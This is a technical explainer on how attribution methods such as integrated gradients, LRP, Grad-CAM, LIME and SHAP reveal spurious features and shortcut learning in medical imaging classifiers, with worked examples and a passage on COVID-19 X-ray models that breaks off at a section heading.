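# Using attribution methods to detect spurious features during model development

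## Why can a model that relies on an irrelevant feature still pass its tests?

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributes to a machine-learning model's output. For images, software usually overlays the scores in colour as a heat map, which some papers call a saliency map. Developers of medical software and other high-stakes systems use these methods during development to check whether a model relies on something irrelevant to its task. For instance, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays may respond to the metal marker that a radiographer places beside the patient and hardly at all to the lungs.

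A model that relies on an irrelevant feature may still classify nine out of ten new images correctly, and that figure doesn't reveal the fault. This happens partly because of how models learn and partly because of where developers get their test data.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and confounders

A developer gives a model thousands of example images, each labeled with the correct answer ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The procedure has no information about why an image has its label, so using any pattern that predicts the label reduces the model's error, even if the pattern has nothing to do with disease.

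A *spurious feature* is an input pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. For example, a model has learned a shortcut if it answers "pneumonia" whenever the marker is on the X-ray. A dataset may contain a spurious feature that a given model does not use, and a model may encode the feature internally without using it. Classifiers can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, for instance, but *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that the presence of such information inside a model is a precondition for shortcut learning and does not prove it.

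A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the feature and the label, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. For example, if one hospital treats most of the severe cases and also uses its own style of marker on its scans, the marker will be correlated with the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real pneumonia classifier with this fault. It had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions then relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

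Many papers use "confounder" loosely to mean the marker itself. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

One of those names is the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, concluded that there was no trick. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst had to change the conditions to discover this,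 because in the usual exhibitions a questioner who knew the answer always stood in view of the horse.

### Training, tuning and test data

Developers usually start with one collection of labelled data and split it at random into three parts. They use the *training data* to set the model's internal numbers, and the *tuning set* to choose between versions of the model, such as two network designs or an earlier and a later point in the same training run. They don't see the *held-out test set* until the model is finished, and then use it to calculate the figure they report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the same division in its glossary and adds that, for medical products, the test data should be independent of the training and tuning data.

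Held-out data are good at catching *overfitting*, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training examples and fails on new ones, but they can miss a shortcut. Randomly splitting a set of X-rays puts the same hospitals, scanners and markers into every part of the data in nearly the same proportions, so a spurious feature that predicts the label in training predicts it about as well in the test. Scores therefore stay high through both model selection and final evaluation, as Delzer and Bender point out, and they overestimate how well the model will do elsewhere.

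In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: the shape of the object, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned.

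The rule a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on how easy each rule is to learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simple ones. A metal marker is bright, sharp-edged and looks much the same on every image, whereas pneumonia is a vague shadow that varies from patient to patient. Collecting more data from the same hospitals does not help, because the marker still predicts the label in the larger dataset.

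The word *validation* has two meanings that are easily confused. Machine-learning papers call the tuning set the validation set, so "validation accuracy" is normally a score on data used in choosing the model. In regulated industries, validation means producing objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. *Formal validation* in this second sense is documented testing that a regulated product must pass, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. A team can truthfully report good validation accuracy before any formal validation has begun.

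The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks device makers not to use "validation" in its machine-learning sense in their submissions. The draft quotes its definition of the word from the US quality rule for devices, but an amended rule took effect on February 2, 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*). The amended text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, refers readers to international standards for general definitions. The word causes the same confusion in radiology journals. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage it and suggest "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing".

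### A marker that predicts the disease

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 held-out X-rays from the same source as its training data, 500 from patients with a disease (positive) and 500 from patients without it (negative). A marker appears on 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A model using the simplest shortcut would label an image positive if the marker is present and negative if it is absent. At a new site, also with 500 patients in each group, the marker appears on 30% of the images in both.

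| Group | Rule's answer | Images, same source | Images, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, marker | right | 450 | 150 |
| Positive, no marker | wrong | 50 | 350 |
| Negative, marker | wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Negative, no marker | right | 450 | 350 |
| **Correct answers** | | **900 (90%)** | **500 (50%)** |

The rule's accuracy is 90% on the held-out data but only 50% at the new site. If the positive and negative groups are the same size, its accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2, where *a* is the share of positives with the marker and *b* is the share of negatives with it. This equals 50% whenever *a* equals *b*, whether both are 30% or any other value.

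Model selection can make the problem worse. Suppose another version of the model bases its output on the lungs and classifies 85% of images correctly at any hospital. The marker rule scores five points higher on tuning data from the original source, so a developer who selects on accuracy discards the better model.

The 100 errors on the held-out data are exactly the images where marker and disease disagree. A developer who sorted the test images by marker would see this without any new data. But sorting requires a record of which images carry the marker, and hardly anyone makes one without already suspecting the marker. Delzer and Bender describe such group labels as rarely available in practice. They also found that tuning becomes unreliable when the tuning set has very few images from the groups where marker and disease disagree.

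A difference in group sizes can hide the failure even at the new site. If 10% of the patients there have the disease, and the marker appears on 5% of images from both sick and healthy patients, the rule is still 86% accurate. Almost all of its correct answers are negatives for healthy patients, and it finds only one sick patient in twenty. For this reason, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. For the marker rule, this is 50% whenever the marker is equally common in both groups, regardless of the disease rate.

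### When an external test misses the shortcut

An *external test* uses data from a site or source that supplied no training data. Testing at the new site in the example exposes the marker rule because marker and disease are unrelated there. They may be related at other external sites, where a test could miss the rule.

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass an external test when hospitals share the practice behind that shortcut. Staff in most hospitals X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine with the beam passing from front to back, while patients who can stand usually have the beam pass from back to front. A model that has learned to recognise bedside images will therefore predict serious illness fairly well in many hospitals. Under the marker formula, the shortcut scores 80% at an outside hospital where *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, and a developer could easily blame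 the drop from 90% on ordinary differences in equipment. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks could also recognise patient sex and beam direction well on outside data, so part of a COVID-19 model's external score might still come from confounders.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Awkwardly, reliance on bedside images would then stop being a shortcut if every available test site shared the same imaging habit. Defining a shortcut by the feature it relies on avoids this problem, but then no test score alone can show whether a model has one. A low external score is also ambiguous, because even a model with no shortcut would lose accuracy if the new site defines the disease differently or sees milder cases.

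A more demanding test uses data in which the correlation is reversed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses this case to illustrate the problem. With the marker on 10% of positives and 90% of negatives, the marker rule would score 10%, too low to be mistaken for an ordinary drop in performance. However, someone has to know about the marker to assemble the data.

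### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Pixels and labels alone are not enough to distinguish a spurious feature from a valid one. The marker and the lung shadow both predict the label, and it takes some knowledge of radiology to see that only the shadow is a sign of disease. Some spurious features are easy to recognize, such as text annotations and patient positioning, which *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives as typical predictors unrelated to pathology.

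It is harder to judge whether patient sex is an irrelevant feature. Müller and Berens treat it as a confounder in models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. That seems right for a model that only reports whether fluid is visible. But many diseases are more common in one sex, and a model that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack would probably be worse if it ignored sex. Even a real association can do harm in the wrong product. If a doctor has already taken the patient's sex into account and then treats the model's output as independent evidence from the image, the doctor counts sex twice.

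Scanner type raises a similar question. Image contrast and sharpness depend on the equipment and its settings, and *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that both can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray data. Yet a portable scanner at the bedside does indicate a sicker patient. Whether a model may use that information depends on what the product is for and how long the hospital's scanning practices will last. If a ward starts using portable scanners for everyone, scanner type immediately stops indicating how sick a patient is.

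A feature can be unfamiliar and still be valid. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine people may want a model that does better than humans. Such a model might use valid signs that no radiologist currently uses. A developer who finds a model relying on an odd part of the image can ask someone who knows the disease and the equipment whether the feature is spurious.

An accuracy score measures how often a model is right on a particular set of data. An attribution method estimates which parts of each input the model's output depended on, so a developer may notice the model's reliance on an irrelevant feature while every test score is still high.

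## How do attribution methods compute which inputs mattered?

Most attribution methods work on one input at a time and explain one of the model's outputs for it, usually the score for a class such as "pneumonia". They assign a score to each part of the input, such as the pixels or patches of an image, or columns like age and blood pressure in a table of patient data.

The most direct method, *occlusion*, covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* applies this to a model that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark in the corner of every cat picture in its training data. Covering that corner with a black box changes the model's answer.

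Occlusion works on any model, but it needs a separate run for every patch. A grid of 14 × 14 patches takes 196 runs, and covering each pixel of a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176. Smaller patches can also give worse results. At a finer resolution, Google PAIR's occlusion map no longer marked the watermarked corner, because covering one small box left the rest of the watermark visible.

Other methods require less computation, avoid the problem of testing one patch at a time, or both. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts many of them into methods that use gradients, methods that change how a signal travels backward through the network, and methods that fit a simple substitute model around a single input.

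### An example with two inputs

Suppose an X-ray model has only two inputs, *lesion* and *marker*, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The image we want to explain has both. Some methods measure contributions against a *baseline input*, which here has neither.

Consider two possible models:

- The additive model's score is lesion + 3 × marker. It is 4 for this image and 0 for the baseline.
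- The capped model's score is min(1, lesion + marker). Either feature alone is enough for the full score of 1, and having both adds nothing.

For the additive model, the obvious attribution is 1 for the lesion and 3 for the marker, and all the applicable methods below give this result. For the capped model, occlusion gives zero to both features, because either one alone keeps the score at 1. But this model would give the full score to a healthy patient whose X-ray had a marker, so a developer looking for shortcuts needs a method that gives the marker a nonzero attribution.

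### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The *gradient* of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. For a model *f* and input *xᵢ*:

gradientᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backward from the output. The same algorithm gives the gradient for every pixel at once, so a full-resolution map takes one forward and one backward pass. The developer needs access to the network's internals, or at least software that returns gradients.

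A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value estimates that input's contribution, a method called *gradient × input*. For the additive model, the gradients are 1 and 3, and the products are also 1 and 3 because both inputs equal 1. For the capped model, lesion + marker is 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change to either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. This problem, called *saturation*, can occur whenever the inputs provide more evidence than the prediction requires.

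Gradient maps of real images also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient of a single pixel while changing an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and found that it fluctuated sharply. They suggested averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGradᵢ = average over *n* copies of ∂f / ∂xᵢ, measured at *x* + random noise

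"SmoothGrad" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. The researchers chose these settings by eye because they had no correct maps to compare against. Using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

SmoothGrad reduces speckle but does little about saturation. If the noise on each input of the capped model has a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum of the two inputs falls below the cap in only about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the average gradient for each input stays very close to zero.

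How a map is coloured also affects how easy it is to read. Gradients can be positive or negative, and software may show the sign or only the size. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of everyday photographs by showing only the size. They also capped values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

### Integrated gradients

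*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by measuring gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as follows, where *x′* is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the software makes a series of images that fade from black to the original. It computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

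In the capped model, lesion and marker rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 until both inputs reach 0.5, when their sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 1 gives each input an attribution of 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and for integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It can also be used to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise adding steps if the total does not match. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

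Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of two numbers, the strength of the lesion (here 1) and the brightness of the marker (here 3). On the path from zero, the lesion is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole score and the marker gets nothing, even though the score would be zero without the marker. Shapley values, described below, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. For someone looking for a shortcut, assigning the marker zero is clearly more dangerous because it hides the model's dependence on the marker.

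### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, the method divides the amount that has arrived among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* gives a common version, the ε-rule (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016)):

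Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Here *Rⱼ* is the amount, called relevance, that has reached neuron *j*. The contribution *zᵢⱼ* is the value of neuron *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of these contributions. The small number ε prevents division by a number close to zero. In the additive model, the lesion contributes 1 and the marker 3 to a total of 4, so a score of 4 gives the lesion a relevance of 1 and the marker a relevance of 3.

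The result is a score for every pixel, usually after adding up its red, green and blue values. This takes about as much computation as one gradient, but the software has to read the network's weights and internal values, and it needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists several such rules, whose maps differ in how sparse they are and how much negative evidence they show.

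LRP's scores can depend on how a network computes its output. Many networks use *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network can compute the capped model as 1 − ReLU(1 − lesion − marker), or as ReLU(lesion + marker) − ReLU(lesion + marker − 1). The two networks give identical outputs for the inputs in this example, but under a version of the rule that leaves constants out of the totals, LRP gives both features 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

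Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to LRP and demonstrate it with another pair of equivalent networks. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it depends only on the function the network computes. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that LRP also has this property, but only for standard rules on certain kinds of network.

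In networks built from ReLUs, the simplest LRP rules come close to gradient × input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that these rules therefore share gradient × input's implicit baseline of zero, which the user never chose.

### Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids called *feature maps*. Each one records where in the image a particular learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* uses the gradient to work out how much each feature map matters for a class, then adds the maps together. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give the calculation in two steps, where *y* is the class score and *Aₖ* is feature map number *k*:

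αₖ = average of ∂y / ∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose one feature map responds to cloudy lung tissue and has a weight α of 0.2, and another responds to sharp metal edges and has a weight of 0.5. A grid cell over the lung has a value of 3 on the tissue map and 0 on the edge map, so its heat is 0.6. A cell over the metal marker in the corner has a value of 0 on the tissue map and 4 on the edge map, so its heat is 2, and the finished map is brightest there.

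Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heatmaps have low resolution. In one network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Software stretches the grid smoothly over the image, which makes the highlighted regions look more precise than they are. If a small marker lies against the patient's shoulder, it may be impossible to tell which of the two the heatmap highlights.

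Averaging the gradient over the grid can also remove a pattern from the map. If the pattern raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another, its average weight is zero. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each position's value by its own gradient.

### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed it to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. For images, it works like this:

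1. Divide the image into *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

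Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where *z* runs over the copies and π(*z*) is the weight given to each. For their image examples, Ribeiro and colleagues limited *g* to ten superpixels.

The two-input example has four possible copies. The capped model outputs 0 when both features are missing and 1 in the other three cases. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5 × lesion + 0.5 × marker. Each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5, but the fit predicts 1.25 for the original image, where the model outputs 1. If the copy with both features missing gets zero weight, both coefficients are zero. So whether LIME reveals the marker depends on how the copies are weighted, a setting most users don't change.

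LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception network took about 10 minutes. Current hardware is much faster, but LIME still needs many more runs of the model than computing a gradient does. Because the copies are random, the scores for the same prediction can also vary each time LIME is used.

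LIME can only find features that its superpixels can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. Differences in contrast between two hospitals' scanners would cause the same problem.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are input features and the payoff is the model's output. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

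φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here, *n* is the number of features and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In the capped model, whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. In the additive model, the lesion always adds 1 and the marker always adds 3.

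The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. That is about a million subsets for 20 features, and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of a 14 × 14 grid. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of faster approximations. *Kernel SHAP* follows LIME's procedure but uses weights that make the linear fit recover the Shapley values:

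weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here *s* is the number of features present and C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. This removes the mismatch of 0.25 in the LIME example. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the subsets, so its scores are estimates.

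Other versions use the model's structure. For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. *Deep SHAP* passes approximate Shapley values back through a neural network. *Tree SHAP* calculates exact values for models made of decision trees, in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

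All of these methods need a way to represent a missing feature, and the choice of representation can create a *false alarm*, an attribution that marks a spurious feature the model does not use. In the earlier dataset, a marker appears on 90% of positive images and 10% of negative ones, and the two groups are the same size. Suppose a lesion is visible on every positive image and no others, and the model ignores the marker, scoring an image 1 if it shows a lesion and 0 otherwise.

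One way to handle a missing feature is to average the model's output over images that match on the known features. With no features known, the average is 0.5. Knowing that the marker is present raises it to 0.9, because most images with markers also have lesions. For an image with both, the Shapley values are 0.3 for the lesion and 0.2 for the marker. Alternatively, the software can fill in the missing feature from other images, whether or not they match on the known features. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for the lesion and 0 for the marker.

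Sarpong and Commey call the fill-in approach the natural one for debugging, but it can produce combinations of feature values that never occur in real data, such as a man with a pregnancy complication. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matched averages, but their practical shortcuts assume that features are independent, which amounts to filling in. Tree SHAP software offers a choice between filling in and an approximation to matching, so a report of SHAP values should name the one used.

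### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Access needed | Resolution | Rough cost per explanation | Capped model: lesion, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | Patch | One run per patch | 0, 0 |
| Input gradient | Gradients | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass | 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Pixel | About 50 gradients | Almost 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Pixel | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.5, 0.5 |
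| LRP | Weights and internal values | Pixel | About one gradient | 0, 0 or 0.5, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | Coarse grid | Less than one gradient | Does not apply |
| LIME | Outputs | Superpixel or column | Often thousands of runs | Depends on the weights |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | Patch or column | 2ⁿ runs for *n* features | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | Patch or column | One run per sampled subset and fill-in example | 0.5, 0.5 |
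| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | Column | Fast and exact | 0.5, 0.5 |

If one gradient takes 20 milliseconds to compute, input gradients for a tuning set of 10,000 images take a little over three minutes. Integrated gradients with 100 steps takes about five and a half hours, which is practical overnight. Processing images in batches shortens this time.

### How the baseline can hide a shortcut

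Integrated gradients multiplies two quantities, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the delta and the cumulated gradients. The delta is the distance between the input and the baseline. If a pixel has the same value in both, its delta is zero and so is its attribution, regardless of how the model uses the pixel.

Suppose a hospital's software covers each patient's name with a black box, and the model has learned that the box predicts disease. With a black baseline, the box's pixels all score exactly zero because they match the baseline, so the attribution map may look clean even though the model's answer depends almost entirely on the box. A white baseline would hide a white metal marker in the same way, although the marker would show up with a black baseline.

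The choice of baseline also affects real features. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) used random noise and a noisy copy of the original image as baselines for images of skin lesions, because a black baseline would have given almost no importance to the dark colour that is strongly associated with melanoma.

Other methods can have the same problem. Gradient × input and the basic LRP rules give zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Occlusion with a black patch leaves a black box unchanged, and LIME cannot detect a marker that matches its grey filling. The plain input gradient has no baseline, so it can still highlight the box.

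Many programs subtract the average pixel value from an image before passing it to the network, so a baseline of zeros can be mid-grey instead of black. Developers should view the baseline as an image before using it.

Sources disagree about the best default baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and contains no sign of any object, and they used black for both everyday photographs and retinal scans. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A blurred baseline can also miss features, because a light blur leaves the middle of a large, uniform box unchanged.

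*Expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from a dataset instead of relying on one. As *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) explains, this means no pixel value is automatically treated as unimportant. The black box has a non-zero difference from any baseline image without a box in that place. Its score shrinks when some baselines do have one. In the additive model, a marker that appears on half of the baselines receives 1.5 instead of 3.

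A developer who already suspects a marker can use the same image without that marker as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate how the baseline changes the attribution with a model that multiplies its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, each gets half of the score against a baseline of zeros. Against a baseline in which only the second input is missing, that input gets all of the score. Both attributions are correct because they explain different comparisons. When the shortcut is unknown, it is safer to compare maps from at least two very different baselines, such as black and white.

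### Which output to attribute

A classifier computes a score for each class, and each score has its own attribution. To check a suspected feature, the developer should explain the score for the class that the feature predicts. For example, if markers are common on pneumonia images, the developer would explain the pneumonia score on images that contain a marker.

The choice of score matters especially for Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU removes everything that lowers that score. If a marker indicates a healthy patient, a map for "pneumonia" may not highlight it. Many medical models have a single output, which is high for disease and low for health. For these models, the developer can reverse the sign of the gradient, as Selvaraju and colleagues do to find regions that count against a class.

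Choosing images that contain the feature matters just as much, because heat maps are poor at showing that something is absent. Google PAIR's watermark model mistook cats for dogs when their pictures had no watermark. The missing watermark probably caused many of these errors, but in a model trained with watermarks on half of its cat pictures, very few of the heat maps for such errors highlighted the empty corner.

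It is usually better to explain a class's raw score than the probability calculated from it. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so their gradients shrink when the model is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the raw score. For the same raw-score gradient, it is therefore about 25 times smaller at 99% confidence than at 50%. With several classes, a probability can also rise because another class's score has fallen, which mixes evidence for one class with evidence against another. Selvaraju and colleagues use the raw score.

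### Explaining one prediction or summarising a dataset

All the methods above explain one prediction at a time. A heat map that highlights a marker in an image suggests that the marker affected that prediction, but it does not show how often this happens. A developer who looks at ten maps can easily miss a feature that appears in 5% of images.

For tables, a common summary is the average absolute value of each column's attributions over many patients. Using absolute values prevents the attributions from cancelling out when a feature raises the score for some patients and lowers it for others.

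Images are harder to summarise because the same feature can appear in different places. Averaging the maps works for a watermark that is always in the same corner but blurs a marker that moves. If the developer knows where the suspected feature is, Google PAIR suggests drawing a rectangle around it and calculating what share of the highest-scoring 0.5% of pixels (about 250 in a 224 × 224 image) fall inside. If the rectangle covers 2% of the image and contains 40% of those pixels, it has 20 times its expected share. The developer can then compare this figure across classes, hospitals or versions of the model.

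Developers who don't already suspect a particular spurious feature have to choose which heat maps to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME, an extension of LIME that selects a small set of explanations that together cover the most important features without much repetition. Other programs group similar heat maps into clusters.

### Methods for different kinds of model

For convolutional networks, Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for coarse maps, and integrated or expected gradients for pixel detail. *An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as the most widely used method of its kind in medical imaging. A sensible routine is to scan many images with Grad-CAM, which takes little compute, then use a pixel-level method to check whether the highlighted area is the marker or the tissue beside it.

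Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a *token*, and mix information between tokens in every layer. *Attention weights* determine how much each token draws from the others. To apply Grad-CAM to these models, developers arrange the patch tokens from a late layer back into a grid and treat them as feature maps, as in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026).

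*Attention rollout* uses the attention weights directly. It follows them through the layers by repeated multiplication:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) × R_(L−1)

Here *A_L* is the table of attention weights in layer *L*, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and *R_L* is the combined result up to that layer. The identity matrix *I* accounts for the part of each token that passes through unchanged. Rollout takes little compute, but it produces the same map for every class, so it cannot separate evidence for pneumonia from evidence against it. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a version that makes the map class-specific by weighting the attention by gradients. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists several other ways to combine attention and gradients.

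LRP also has versions for transformers, with special rules for attention. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 network designs and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Grad-CAM, for example, failed on designs that use a simplified form of attention. The paper's own LRP variant passed on all the designs, judged by whether its scores added up correctly and agreed with Shapley values. These criteria are indirect and not enough to show that a map is faithful to the model. A developer who changes the network's design should therefore check the attribution method again.

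For tabular data, the usual choice is Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees and Kernel SHAP or LIME for other models. Sarpong and Commey recommend the fill-in version of Tree SHAP as the default. They suggest also discussing the matched version when columns are related by design, such as a hospital's code and its scanner model.

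## What has attribution exposed in medical and other models?

The best-documented case involves models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In 2020, several research groups published neural networks that seemed to do this almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reviewed these publications and found that many groups had taken all their positive images from one set of sources and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, would predict the label.

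### COVID-19 images from separate sources

The researchers built a similar dataset and trained their own models on it. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, 312 of which showed patients with COVID-19. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

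They built a second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer spurious features. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several. The two groups still differed in their mix of hospitals and in when the X-rays were taken.

The researchers tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation with a chapter on the study, gives the following areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

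| Training data | Held-out images, same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US negatives, online positives | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs, including three that other groups had developed specifically for COVID-19, showed similar drops.

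Milder cases or a different definition of the disease could also have explained the drop, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The drop remained, which makes shortcuts the more likely explanation.

The suspicion came from the origin of the data, and the external test strengthened it. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes the same order of events, in which the researchers saw performance fall on new data and then looked for the specific shortcuts.

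### What the heat maps marked

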